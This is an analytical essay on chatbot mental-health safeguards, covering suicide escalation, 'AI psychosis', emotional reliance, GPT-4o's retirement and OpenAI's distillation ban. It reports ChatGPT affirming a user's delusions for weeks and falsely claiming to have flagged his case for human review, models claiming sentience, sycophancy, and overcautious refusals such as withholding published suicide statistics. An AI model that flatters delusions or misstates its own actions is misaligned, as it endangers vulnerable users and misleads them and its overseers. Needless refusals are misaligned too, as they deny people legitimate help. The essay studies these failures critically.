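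In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the version released that August. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so ordinary failure rates should be much lower than 9%. It estimated that undesired responses in ordinary use had fallen by 65%. Clinicians who compared 630 responses found 52% fewer undesired ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations.

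These are OpenAI's own figures, an automated grader produced the 91%, and nobody measured what happened to the users. "Desired" means consistent with OpenAI's guidelines. Clinicians judging whether responses were good agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so a competent psychiatrist would still often disagree with a model that followed the guidelines perfectly.

Outside researchers found more uneven results. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues (2025) asked 13 clinicians to rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions rated highest-risk. At the next level down, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. But Gemini's caution also meant that it often refused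 to give even basic statistics on suicide.

That test used single questions and came out before OpenAI's October update. In November 2025, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and a Stanford psychiatry lab tested four leading chatbots by posing as teenagers. They found the chatbots had become better at handling explicit mentions of suicide but still missed scattered clues and did worse as conversations grew longer. All of these models are now old, but the pattern still matters because it matches the weakness OpenAI had admitted to in August, and because the new triggers were meant for hints and long conversations.

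A model that reacts to hints will flag many people who are in no danger, as OpenAI accepts in a footnote. The harm depends on what the flag triggers. An unnecessary police visit would harm a person who isn't suicidal far more than an unnecessary hotline number, which takes only a few seconds of her time.

### From refusal to telling someone else

In 2022 a company that detected self-harm content could block it or act against the account. By August 2025 ChatGPT was referring suicidal users to a crisis line (988 in the United States, Samaritans in Britain) and suggesting breaks in very long sessions. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 to give a partial or general answer where an earlier model would have refused. OpenAI later began moving conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason before they reply, as its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) explains.

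All of this involves only the user and the software. Involving another person is a larger step, and OpenAI took it first for threats to others. The August statement describes a small team that reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm someone else, and that could refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI did not tell the police about users who were a danger only to themselves, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT unusually private.

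For teenagers, that policy lasted three weeks. On 16 September 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would put safety "ahead of privacy and freedom for teens" (Brandom, 2025, *OpenAI will apply new restrictions to ChatGPT users under 18*). If a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. The parental controls it introduced that autumn are more cautious than that announcement suggests. A parent and a teenager have to link their accounts, trained reviewers look at a case before an alert goes out, and the parent learns only what is needed to protect the child.

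For adults, the August position seems to have held. In April 2026 OpenAI said it would notify the police about imminent and credible threats to *others*, while a suicidal adult would get crisis resources and, in the most serious cases, advice to seek emergency help. It also planned to let adults name a trusted contact who could be notified if the adult seemed to need support.

The trusted contact is probably the best of these ideas, because the person at risk chooses in advance who will be told. A parental alert doesn't offer that choice. Suppose a girl writes that she can't go on living in the same house as her stepfather, who hits her. If he is the parent on the linked account, the alert goes to him. Human reviewers may catch this, which is a strong reason to have them, but only if they read enough of the conversation to see the problem, and the more they read, the less privacy she has.

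In their complaint, the Raines understandably fault OpenAI for removing a safeguard that ended conversations about suicide. But ending the conversation also cuts off a user who has told nobody else. A model can instead keep talking to someone while refusing to help with a suicide plan. The Raines allege that ChatGPT kept talking to their son and also kept helping him with his plan.

### Age as a reason for broader rules

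OpenAI's policy of 20 November 2026 prohibits exposing people under 18 to graphic self-harm content, "promoting unhealthy dieting or exercise behavior to minors", and shaming or stigmatizing minors' "body type or appearance". OpenAI says the update clarified protections for children and teenagers. That is at least partly fair, since a year earlier the company was already reducing "extreme beauty ideals" in the version of ChatGPT for minors.

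Fox News reports that the model specification now also requires models to take extra care with body image and eating when users are aged 13 to 17, and to put protection ahead of these users' autonomy when safety risks appear. OpenAI has also offered other developers ready-made rules for teenagers, including one on "harmful body ideals and behaviors", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026).

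Age is a good reason for some of these restrictions. Eating disorders often begin in adolescence, teenagers have less experience to help them judge a chatbot's confident answers, and most societies already let adults restrict what children may do for their own good. A rule that would be condescending to a 40-year-old may be reasonable for a 14-year-old. But a company that restricts a subject for minors still needs some reason to think that the subject hurts them.

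The limits on firearms questions show the problem. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* on 1 November 2026 that the new restrictions apply even if a question "appears harmless". The argument for caution is serious, because keeping guns away from people at risk is a well-supported way to prevent suicides, and school shootings are a separate danger. But a pupil writing about the rifles of the First World War gets no closer to a gun by learning their names. A boy who has found a loaded pistol at a friend's house and wants to know what to do needs an answer at once. A rule that deliberately disregards how harmless a question looks can easily block his question too, unless OpenAI has made an exception for safety advice.

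Broader rules for minors also affect adults. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behaviour, and when it isn't confident, it gives them the under-18 version until they verify their age. This is a sensible way to protect teenagers who lie about their age, but it means that adults who would rather not identify themselves may be subject to rules that are justified only for minors.

### What California requires

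California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, made part of the crisis response a legal duty from 1 January 2026. It applies to *companion chatbots*, meaning AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Customer service bots and some video game characters are exempt. The definition covers products that people buy for companionship and, arguably, general assistants such as ChatGPT.

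To run such a chatbot, an operator must have and publish a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis line. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it isn't one. The operator must tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

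The law is narrower than the companies' own rules. It doesn't mention body image or dieting, and it doesn't require anyone to call parents or the police. Its weakest point is that it collects a count of referrals. That count goes up when a chatbot helps more people in danger, but it also goes up when the chatbot gives hotline numbers to novelists, and Adam Raine's conversations would have scored well on it.

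The risk of lawsuits also favors caution, because a family can sue a company for missing a warning sign, but hardly anyone will sue over a refusal to discuss *Hamlet*. A company that responds to this incentive will set its threshold for intervening lower than the evidence alone would justify.

### Do wide triggers keep people from talking?

The main objection is that people who expect a lecture, or a phone call to their parents, will stop saying what they feel. Psychotherapy research provides decent evidence for this. Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"*, asked 66 people who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists why they had done so. Seventy percent cited fear of being hospitalized against their will. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced or controlled. The sample is small and includes only people who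 had kept quiet, so we can't use it to estimate how common concealment is. A chatbot also can't commit anyone to a hospital. But a chatbot that may alert a parent gives a teenager a similar reason to keep quiet, or to move to a model with no safeguards at all.

Restrictions on discussing suicide also hinder writers and researchers. A public health student who asked Gemini for suicide statistics in 2025 might have got none, even though health agencies publish them for people to use. In September 2025, Altman said ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, without giving instructions, but should not discuss suicide with a teenager even for creative writing. OpenAI's account of how Adam got around the warnings explains the rule for teenagers. But the rule is a heavy restriction on a 16-year-old who wants to write about a friend's death, and it removes a way of approaching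 the subject that may be easier than talking about herself.

Clinicians have a good reply to part of the objection. Research suggests that asking about suicide doesn't put the idea into someone's head, though many people fear it will. In *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs*, Gould and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned 2,342 students at six New York high schools to a questionnaire with or without questions about suicide. Those who got the questions were no more distressed or suicidal afterwards than those who didn't. Students who were depressed or had previously attempted suicide seemed, if anything, slightly better off for being asked. So a model that responds to a faint hint by gently asking whether the user is thinking about suicide is doing roughly what a doctor would, and the question probably won't hurt users who aren't.

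The reply supports a low threshold for asking, but it gives no support for refusing to talk and little for contacting other people based on a hint. A therapist who asks the same question has usually explained beforehand when she would have to break confidentiality, so the patient knows what an honest answer could lead to. OpenAI tells parents that an alert may follow "possible signs of serious self harm", which doesn't tell a teenager what she could say without triggering one. If OpenAI explained to her, before she confided anything, what would lead a reviewer to contact her parents, she might still stay silent, but not out of fear of not knowing what would happen.

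## "AI psychosis" and emotional reliance, 2023 to 2026

In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots could be dangerous for people prone to delusions. He had no patients to report on, but he had tried ChatGPT himself. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* quotes him calling the idea a "gut feeling". According to *The Parallel Consultation*, he reasoned that the conversations seem real while the technology behind them is hard to understand, which leaves room for paranoia.

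In October 2025 OpenAI described one category for users who show signs of psychosis or mania and another, *emotional reliance*, for users who are too attached to the model. It announced the two together and measured them in the same way, but they raise different problems. Hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should tell a user he is immortal, whereas people disagree a great deal about how much company an adult should get from a machine.

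"AI psychosis" is a popular label for delusions or mania that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. No diagnostic manual lists it. A *delusion* is a belief that a person keeps no matter the evidence against it. *Psychosis* is a broader condition that can also involve hallucinations and disorganized thought. *Mania* is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, sometimes with delusions.

### Allan Brooks

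Most of the early cases for Østergaard's hypothesis came from journalists. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) describes one of them, a 35-year-old man with a history of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia who came to believe that OpenAI's executives had killed an AI entity called Juliet. He threatened to kill the executives and died after attacking police with a knife. By July 2025, there were enough such reports for Østergaard to subtitle *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025) "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases".

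The best documented case is Allan Brooks, who spent nearly a month in May 2025 believing that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the transcripts, which run to over a million words, with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that ChatGPT convinced Brooks he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and urged him to report them to the National Security Agency. It also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and treated supposed signals from his future self as evidence that he could not die.

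When Brooks realized what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally". When he doubted this, it said that it had raised a flag manually. A few hours later, it said that the conversation was marked for human review as a serious incident. These claims were false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not request a review or see whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation.

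Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering his transcripts. Support replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He asked for someone in safety or legal to read his report and got a general message about chatbots making mistakes, and a third attempt was also unsuccessful.

The transcripts are strong evidence that a chatbot can affirm and elaborate a delusion for weeks, but weaker evidence that it caused the delusion, because nobody knows what Brooks would have come to believe that month without the chatbot. But OpenAI could have fixed two of the failures without detecting anyone's mental state or using a psychiatric category. It could have made the model describe its own functions accurately and had support staff read reports of harm. Both changes would help every user.

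### What a long conversation does to a model

Researchers mostly blame *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its users. It comes partly from training, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind that was rated highly. People tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, argue that this creates a loop in which the user shapes the model's replies and the replies then shape the user's beliefs.

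The length of a conversation affects a model's replies because the model produces each one from the conversation so far. The original ChatGPT could process about 3,000 words, so its replies soon stopped reflecting how an exchange had started. Some later models can process more than a million tokens and also use details from earlier conversations. After weeks of talk about secret discoveries, most of the text a model works from presents those discoveries as real.

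Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, tested this with an invented user called Lee, who was depressed and withdrawn. A researcher played Lee in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. By the end, Lee believed he lived in a computer simulation and could edit it, and the model had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious. The researchers then gave five models the whole conversation, its first 50 turns or none of it, presented as though each model had written the replies. Each model answered the same prompts, and people rated the answers.

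GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave high-risk answers that tended to get worse as the conversation grew longer, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more firmly as it went on. These two often used the relationship they had established with Lee, admitting earlier mistakes so that Lee would not feel betrayed. Because only the model and the amount of conversation varied, this is good evidence about what causes a model to affirm delusions, but it can't show how the answers would have affected a real person in Lee's position. All five models are now old, but the two that did well showed that developers could prevent the problem without ending the conversation.

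ChatGPT also responded poorly to single messages. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) describes a study in which researchers gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 statements typical of psychosis and 79 neutral ones of similar length. Two clinicians rated the replies. The odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times higher for the psychotic statements than for the neutral ones on the free version, and about nine times higher on the paid GPT-5 version. The ratios are this large partly because the models rarely mishandle neutral statements, but the paid version's lower ratio is still a real improvement.

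### Patients, records and chat logs

The evidence about people is less conclusive. A Danish study, presented in Aarhus University's *New research*, screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 patients, most often by strengthening delusions. The records also described patients using chatbots in ways that might help, such as to make sense of their symptoms or ease loneliness. The researchers say they have not documented a direct causal link. The 38 cases also don't give a rate of harm, because no one had systematically asked the patients about chatbots. Østergaard, who led the study, thinks there are many more cases.

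In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 73 patients who had a psychotic disorder and whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. In 28 of them, chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis. Another 17 had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes, and 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

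Of the 28 patients whose psychosis seemed to have worsened, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the neutral users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. That may be right, but doctors probably also ask more about recent habits when they first meet a patient, so they are more likely to record chatbot use. In 18 cases, the chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms. Only three patients fitted the pattern most familiar from press reports, in which a chatbot sets off psychosis in a healthy person.

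Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish cause. The raters relied on what clinicians had written, so the study counts cases in which somebody suspected the chatbot. They also put the prevalence at 0.013% of patients and say this converges with OpenAI's estimates for its users. The resemblance means little, because their figure covers psychiatric patients over more than three years, and only those whose clinicians happened to write about AI, while OpenAI counted people who used ChatGPT in a given week.

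A single case can be more suggestive about cause because the timing is visible. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and then for advice about himself. Within eight weeks he was severely manic. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT kept confirming these beliefs. He wrote to several politicians before entering a psychiatric ward. Seven months after leaving the ward, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

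Doctors found no sign of drugs or physical illness, which makes the chatbot a plausible cause. But bipolar disorder often begins at that age, and people becoming manic tend to sleep less and talk more, so the illness may have been a cause of the heavy chatbot use as well as a result of it. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* reports another case, in which the clinicians judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors and not the main cause.

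Buck and Maheux looked for the same connection outside hospitals. In July 2025 they surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25, using a standard questionnaire that screens for early symptoms of psychosis. People with high scores were no more likely than others to have tried chatbots, but among those who had, 22% used them several times a day, compared with 10% of people with low scores. Nearly half regarded a chatbot as a therapist, compared with 22%. A quarter agreed that AI had shown them how others were trying to control their actions, compared with 6%. Because the survey was taken at a single time, it can't show whether the chatbots worsened the symptoms or the symptoms led people to the chatbots.

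*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) drew on the richest material, 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers used a language model to label every message for 28 features they had defined. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbot implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its own. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Romantic talk may keep people in a conversation, or people who are already absorbed may both stay longer and talk romantically. The study also had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm.

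Østergaard told his university that he was "quite certain" chatbots could cause delusions, but added that his opinion was "quite uninteresting" until someone tested it. Chatbots probably make some existing delusions worse, as experiments with models, chat logs and clinical notes all suggest. It is much less certain how often they cause delusions in healthy people. A study that recorded chatbot use before anyone fell ill would help most.

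### Why psychiatrists dispute the label

Au Yeung and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to recognize a new clinical entity, and they use "AI psychosis" only when discussing the popular term. The term implies a cause that nobody has established. It also misdescribes the symptoms, since most reported patients have delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thought that usually accompany them in psychosis. Nicholls and colleagues therefore write "AI-associated delusions". Existing diagnoses may be enough, and doctors could record the chatbot as a trigger or stress, as they would a bereavement. There is also a risk of stigma, and of what Au Yeung and colleagues call "conceptual overreach", in which people start to treat ordinary experiences as illness.

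The label "AI psychosis" has some practical advantages. A doctor who has heard of it may ask a new patient about chatbots, and health agencies could collect reports of harm as they do for side effects of medicines. Recognition of gaming disorder raised awareness in a similar way. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, keep the term as a description without making a causal claim. But the label became popular well ahead of the research. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual.

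Au Yeung and colleagues report that people already apply the term "AI psychosis" to mania without psychosis, intense emotional dependence and ordinary heavy use. In December 2025, American state attorneys general warned AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" AI. In that warning, "delusional" describes a program's output rather than a patient's belief, so it could cover any confident mistake.

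Research definitions can also widen the concept. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, counts it as a severe failure when an AI confirms delusional beliefs. Its examples of questionable beliefs include widely debunked conspiracy theories and claims that mainstream science rejects, which many people with no mental illness believe. A psychiatrist would ask whether the belief is fixed and whether it is normal in the person's culture. A model that scores a transcript by this definition mostly has to determine whether the belief is false, so disputes about misinformation recur under a medical label.

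Belief in conscious machines is an even harder case. Moore and colleagues include it among their signs of delusional content, though they warn that these signs also occur in conversations without delusions. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a July 2026 YouGov poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults thought AI systems were already conscious. They may well be wrong, but a belief that common can't be a symptom by itself. A man who thinks his chatbot has feelings and goes to work as usual is in a different position from one who stops sleeping because he believes it has chosen him to free it.

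### How OpenAI turned the concern into categories

In its October 2025 announcement, OpenAI described a five-step process. The company first defines the problem by mapping kinds of harm, then measures them using tests, real conversations and user research. Outside experts review the definitions. The company then trains the model and changes the product to reduce bad outcomes, and finally measures again and adjusts. The definitions go into taxonomies that describe what a sensitive conversation looks like and what the model should and shouldn't do in one. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating the model's replies or giving advice.

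The mental health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania as well as "less severe signals, such as isolated delusions". OpenAI started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and because its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression. The emotional reliance taxonomy is meant to distinguish healthy use from cases where people may have become exclusively attached to the model "at the expense of real-world relationships, their well-being ...".

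Until then, OpenAI's standard safety tests in this area had covered suicide and self-harm. OpenAI then added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the tests for all future models. Non-suicidal emergencies are a new harm, with its own victims and its own causes. Adding emotional reliance goes further, because it tests for a way of living that may or may not lead to illness.

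| OpenAI's estimate | Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Compliant replies in difficult test conversations, August 2025 model and updated model | 27%, then 92% | 50%, then 97% |
| Fall in non-compliant replies in ordinary use | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 42% |

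As with the self-harm results, "compliant" only means consistent with OpenAI's own definitions. OpenAI used the taxonomies both to train the model and to measure its performance, so a rise from 27% to 92% shows that the model learned what OpenAI wanted it to.

The clinicians' ratings also improved less than the automated test results. In the automated tests, non-compliant replies about psychosis and mania fell by almost 90%, from 73% to 8%, while clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies. The comparison isn't exact, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the automated tests compared it with an earlier GPT-5. Still, the largest gains appeared in the tests that depend most directly on OpenAI's definitions.

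### How many flags would be correct?

OpenAI gave no error rates for its detection of these rare conversations, but a hypothetical detector shows how much error rates matter. Suppose that ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, as it did in October 2025, and that 0.07% of them really show signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of those users (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9% of everyone else (its specificity). Both accuracy figures are invented and generous.

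- Users with signs: 800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000. The detector flags 90% of them, or 504,000.
- Users without signs: 799,440,000. The detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or about 799,000.
- Share of flags that are correct: 504,000 ÷ 1,303,000, or about 39%.

About six in ten flagged users would therefore show no signs of psychosis or mania. If specificity were 99%, which is still respectable for a medical test, only about 6% of flags would be correct.

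The same arithmetic gives some reason to doubt the 0.07% estimate itself. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy users would report a prevalence of about 0.1% even if nobody was ill. OpenAI's estimate is informative only if its methods wrongly flagged a smaller share of healthy users than that, or if it corrected for false alarms. The company described the figures as initial estimates that could change materially.

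Automated labels can be wrong quite often, even among people known to be in trouble. Moore and colleagues checked by hand all 133 user messages that their model had labelled as expressing violent thoughts, and confirmed 82 of them (62%). They had set a high threshold for this label, and all the messages came from people who reported serious harm. Accurate detection is much harder across the messages of 800 million people.

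### How far did the clinicians agree?

The rate at which OpenAI's clinicians agreed, 71% to 77%, sounds better than it is. Two people who guessed at random would also agree fairly often, so researchers use a statistic called *Cohen's kappa* to remove the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Calculating it requires knowing how often the clinicians chose each label, which OpenAI did not say. Two hypothetical cases assume 74% agreement, the middle of OpenAI's range, and that the two clinicians use the labels in the same proportions as each other.

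If each clinician calls half of the replies desirable, they would agree by chance 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). Kappa is then 0.24 ÷ 0.50, or 0.48, which most researchers would call moderate. If each calls 80% of the replies desirable, chance agreement rises to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and kappa falls to 0.06 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.19, which is hardly better than chance. An uneven split like this is quite possible with a good model, because most of its replies will be acceptable.

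Moore and colleagues reported that their labelling model matched the human majority on 77.9% of messages, with a kappa of 0.566. They drew half of the sample from messages the model had flagged, which probably kept the labels fairly balanced. Agreement varied widely between labels. The kappa between model and humans was only 0.08 on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its own abilities, as ChatGPT did when Brooks asked it to report his case.

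The taxonomies can still be useful despite low agreement, because clinicians may agree on which replies are dangerous and differ about tone. The published figures are not detailed enough to tell whether this is so. A company that scores a model at 92% or 97% should also publish kappa for each category and the proportions used to calculate it, since a precise score can easily mislead when experts apply the underlying standard inconsistently.

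### Delusions and company

Training a model not to affirm delusions can be justified without settling what causes them. When a frightened man writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, he loses nothing if the model declines to agree. In OpenAI's published example, the model replies that no outside force can steal thoughts, takes his fear seriously and suggests people who could help. If he is writing a novel and the model mistakes it for a delusion, he can explain. The possible harm is severe and the restriction burdens users little, so even the present evidence is enough to justify it.

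Emotional reliance needs a different argument. Part of OpenAI's definition describes ordinary harm. A father who leaves his children waiting at school because he is talking to a chatbot has neglected an obligation, regardless of anyone's views about AI. But the phrase "at the expense of real-world relationships" can also describe a widow who talks to ChatGPT every evening and has stopped going to a bridge club she never liked. She knows that ChatGPT is software, sleeps well and pays her bills. Two people could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether something has gone wrong in her life. Their disagreement is about values, and clinicians have no special authority to settle it.

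OpenAI's own example goes further than its definition. A user says he likes talking to AIs more than to real people, but he mentions no neglected friend or duty. The model replies that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and that he deserves connection with others too. It ends with a good question, asking what makes these conversations feel easier. But the rest of the reply assumes that people have been giving him good things, which he never said.

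*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people can develop even when nothing in the conversation is overtly unsafe, and that they may precede a worse crisis. If attachment is often an early stage of delusion, a company that waits for the delusion will act too late. The chat logs offer some support, since the chatbot was 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience within the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest. But those logs come only from people who were harmed, so they can't show how many attached users never become ill.

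Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots should not express love or friendship or misrepresent their sentience. The rule about sentience fits the evidence better than a judgment about how attached the user is, because reviewers can check a transcript for false claims about the model without deciding how many friends a user should have. A ban on all affection would also deny romantic fiction to some adults who want it and know that it is fiction. Moore and colleagues respond that one participant started with fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of his character. That is a reason for a model to step out of the story when a user seems to believe it, but one case is weak support for denying the story to everyone.

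### Rerouting and the end of GPT-4o

Users openly resisted when OpenAI began using its categories to decide which model answered them. In August 2025 the company had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users had grown attached to the older model's warmth, and their protests led OpenAI to restore it for subscribers within days. Altman conceded that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake.

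In September OpenAI began *rerouting* messages that its system classified as sensitive to a different model, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Subscribers noticed the change in tone and objected that the switch happened without clear notice, that ordinary expressions of emotion could trigger it, and that adults who had paid for one model were getting another. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switches were temporary and applied to individual messages, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. This partly answered the complaint about secrecy, but users would think to ask only if they already suspected a switch.

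On 14 October, Altman went further. He said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said the company would relax the restrictions in most cases, arguing that it now had better tools for the serious ones. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI published the taxonomies and made emotional reliance a standard test. The two decisions are compatible if the tools can identify the serious cases, and the missing error rates would show whether they can.

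OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that it had built what people liked about the model into its successors. For users who regarded GPT-4o as a companion, a similar personality in another model was no replacement. The 0.1% share is larger than the 0.07% that had justified a new safety category. OpenAI can fairly answer that psychosis is much worse than losing a favourite model, but that argument depends on severity, and the small percentage is no reason to dismiss the people who objected. Nicholls and colleagues' results would have been a better reason to retire GPT-4o than its low use.

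GPT-4o's retirement largely ended the argument about switching away from it, because ChatGPT users can no longer select it. The policy continues because OpenAI's October 2025 commitment applies to every later model. The standard for emotional reliance therefore now reaches users mainly through training, which involves no visible switch for them to object to. The category governs how the model replies and does not make attachment grounds for closing a user's account.

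That is much milder than a ban, and an unwanted remark about friends would irritate most people only for a moment. It would bother the widow more, because she comes for the tone of the conversation. OpenAI could reduce this problem by keeping firm limits on affirming delusions for everyone, while letting adults turn off reminders about human company unless there are signs of neglect, lost sleep or a belief that the model loves them back.

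## Rules on training rival models, unapproved safety testing and cruelty to models

A chatbot's reminder about human contact is at least meant to help the user, but some rules in the current policies mainly protect the AI company or the model itself. Such rules can be reasonable without being safety rules. A restaurant, for example, can fairly forbid its cooks to take recipes to a competitor, but that ban would be out of place among its fire regulations.

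### Training rival models

Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one's answers, a technique called *distillation*. It costs far less than building the same abilities from scratch, so companies use it on their own models and would like to use it on their competitors' models.

OpenAI has prohibited using its output to develop models "that compete with our products and services" since at least its *Business terms* (2023). Its *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals, list this as an example of "illegal, harmful, or abusive activity" but mention no harm other than competition. When OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of training on OpenAI's models, it complained that DeepSeek had breached those terms, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek accused of training its models on OpenAI’s content*.

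OpenAI gives a safety reason for the ban in the usage policy that took effect on 20 November 2026. It argues that capable models need safeguards in proportion to their risks before anyone deploys them, and that training on its models' outputs can transfer the capabilities without the safeguards. The ban now covers scoring answers, writing training tasks and filtering data as well as copying text. It applies to contractors who supply the material but never train a model, and to firms that run an evaluation and later reuse the outputs for training.

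| Document | What it bans | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business terms, 2023 | Using output to develop competing models | Classifiers and similar models that the customer doesn't distribute or sell; fine-tuning OpenAI's own models |
| OpenAI, terms for individuals, January 2026 | Using output to develop competing models | None in the clause |
| OpenAI, usage policy, November 2026 | Producing, scoring or selecting training material for models meant as substitutes for OpenAI's | Uses that the customer's contract permits; case-by-case approval |
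| Anthropic, usage policy, November 2026 | Using outputs to train any AI model | Prior authorization |

The factual part of OpenAI's argument is probably right. Many safeguards, such as the classifiers that block messages and the staff who close accounts, stay with the original company when a rival trains on its model's answers. If the rival then publishes its own model for download, nobody can cut off a dangerous user. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic adds, without giving figures, that in its own research a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects, because better reasoning helps with nearly everything. Anthropic also reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of leading American models, a capability that is dangerous in itself. Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's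 Fable because of its safeguards and turned to two models that it thought were less well protected.

But training on another model's outputs can also transfer safeguards. Training on STAR-1, a set of model-written examples that GPT-4o graded, roughly doubled one small model's share of safe responses. A competitor that used an OpenAI model to grade safety examples for its own chatbot would now break OpenAI's rule, even though it was trying to add the safeguards that OpenAI complains are missing.

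The ban depends on whether a model competes with OpenAI's products, not on its safeguards, which suggests that safeguards are not the reason for the ban. Suppose one company builds a general assistant with stricter filters than OpenAI's and publishes its test results, while another builds a narrow model that predicts how toxic a chemical is and releases it with no safeguards. The section bars the first company from training on OpenAI's outputs. It may well allow the second to do so, because the chemistry model is no substitute for anything OpenAI sells, though the separate ban on weapons development could apply.

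The policy has no standing exception for a careful competitor. It allows exceptions in the customer's contract, and OpenAI's *Services Agreement* likewise bans competing models "except for a Permitted Exception". OpenAI may also approve otherwise prohibited uses that benefit society, and it considers the partner's safeguards among other factors. A careful competitor could therefore ask for approval, but granting it would help a rival take OpenAI's customers.

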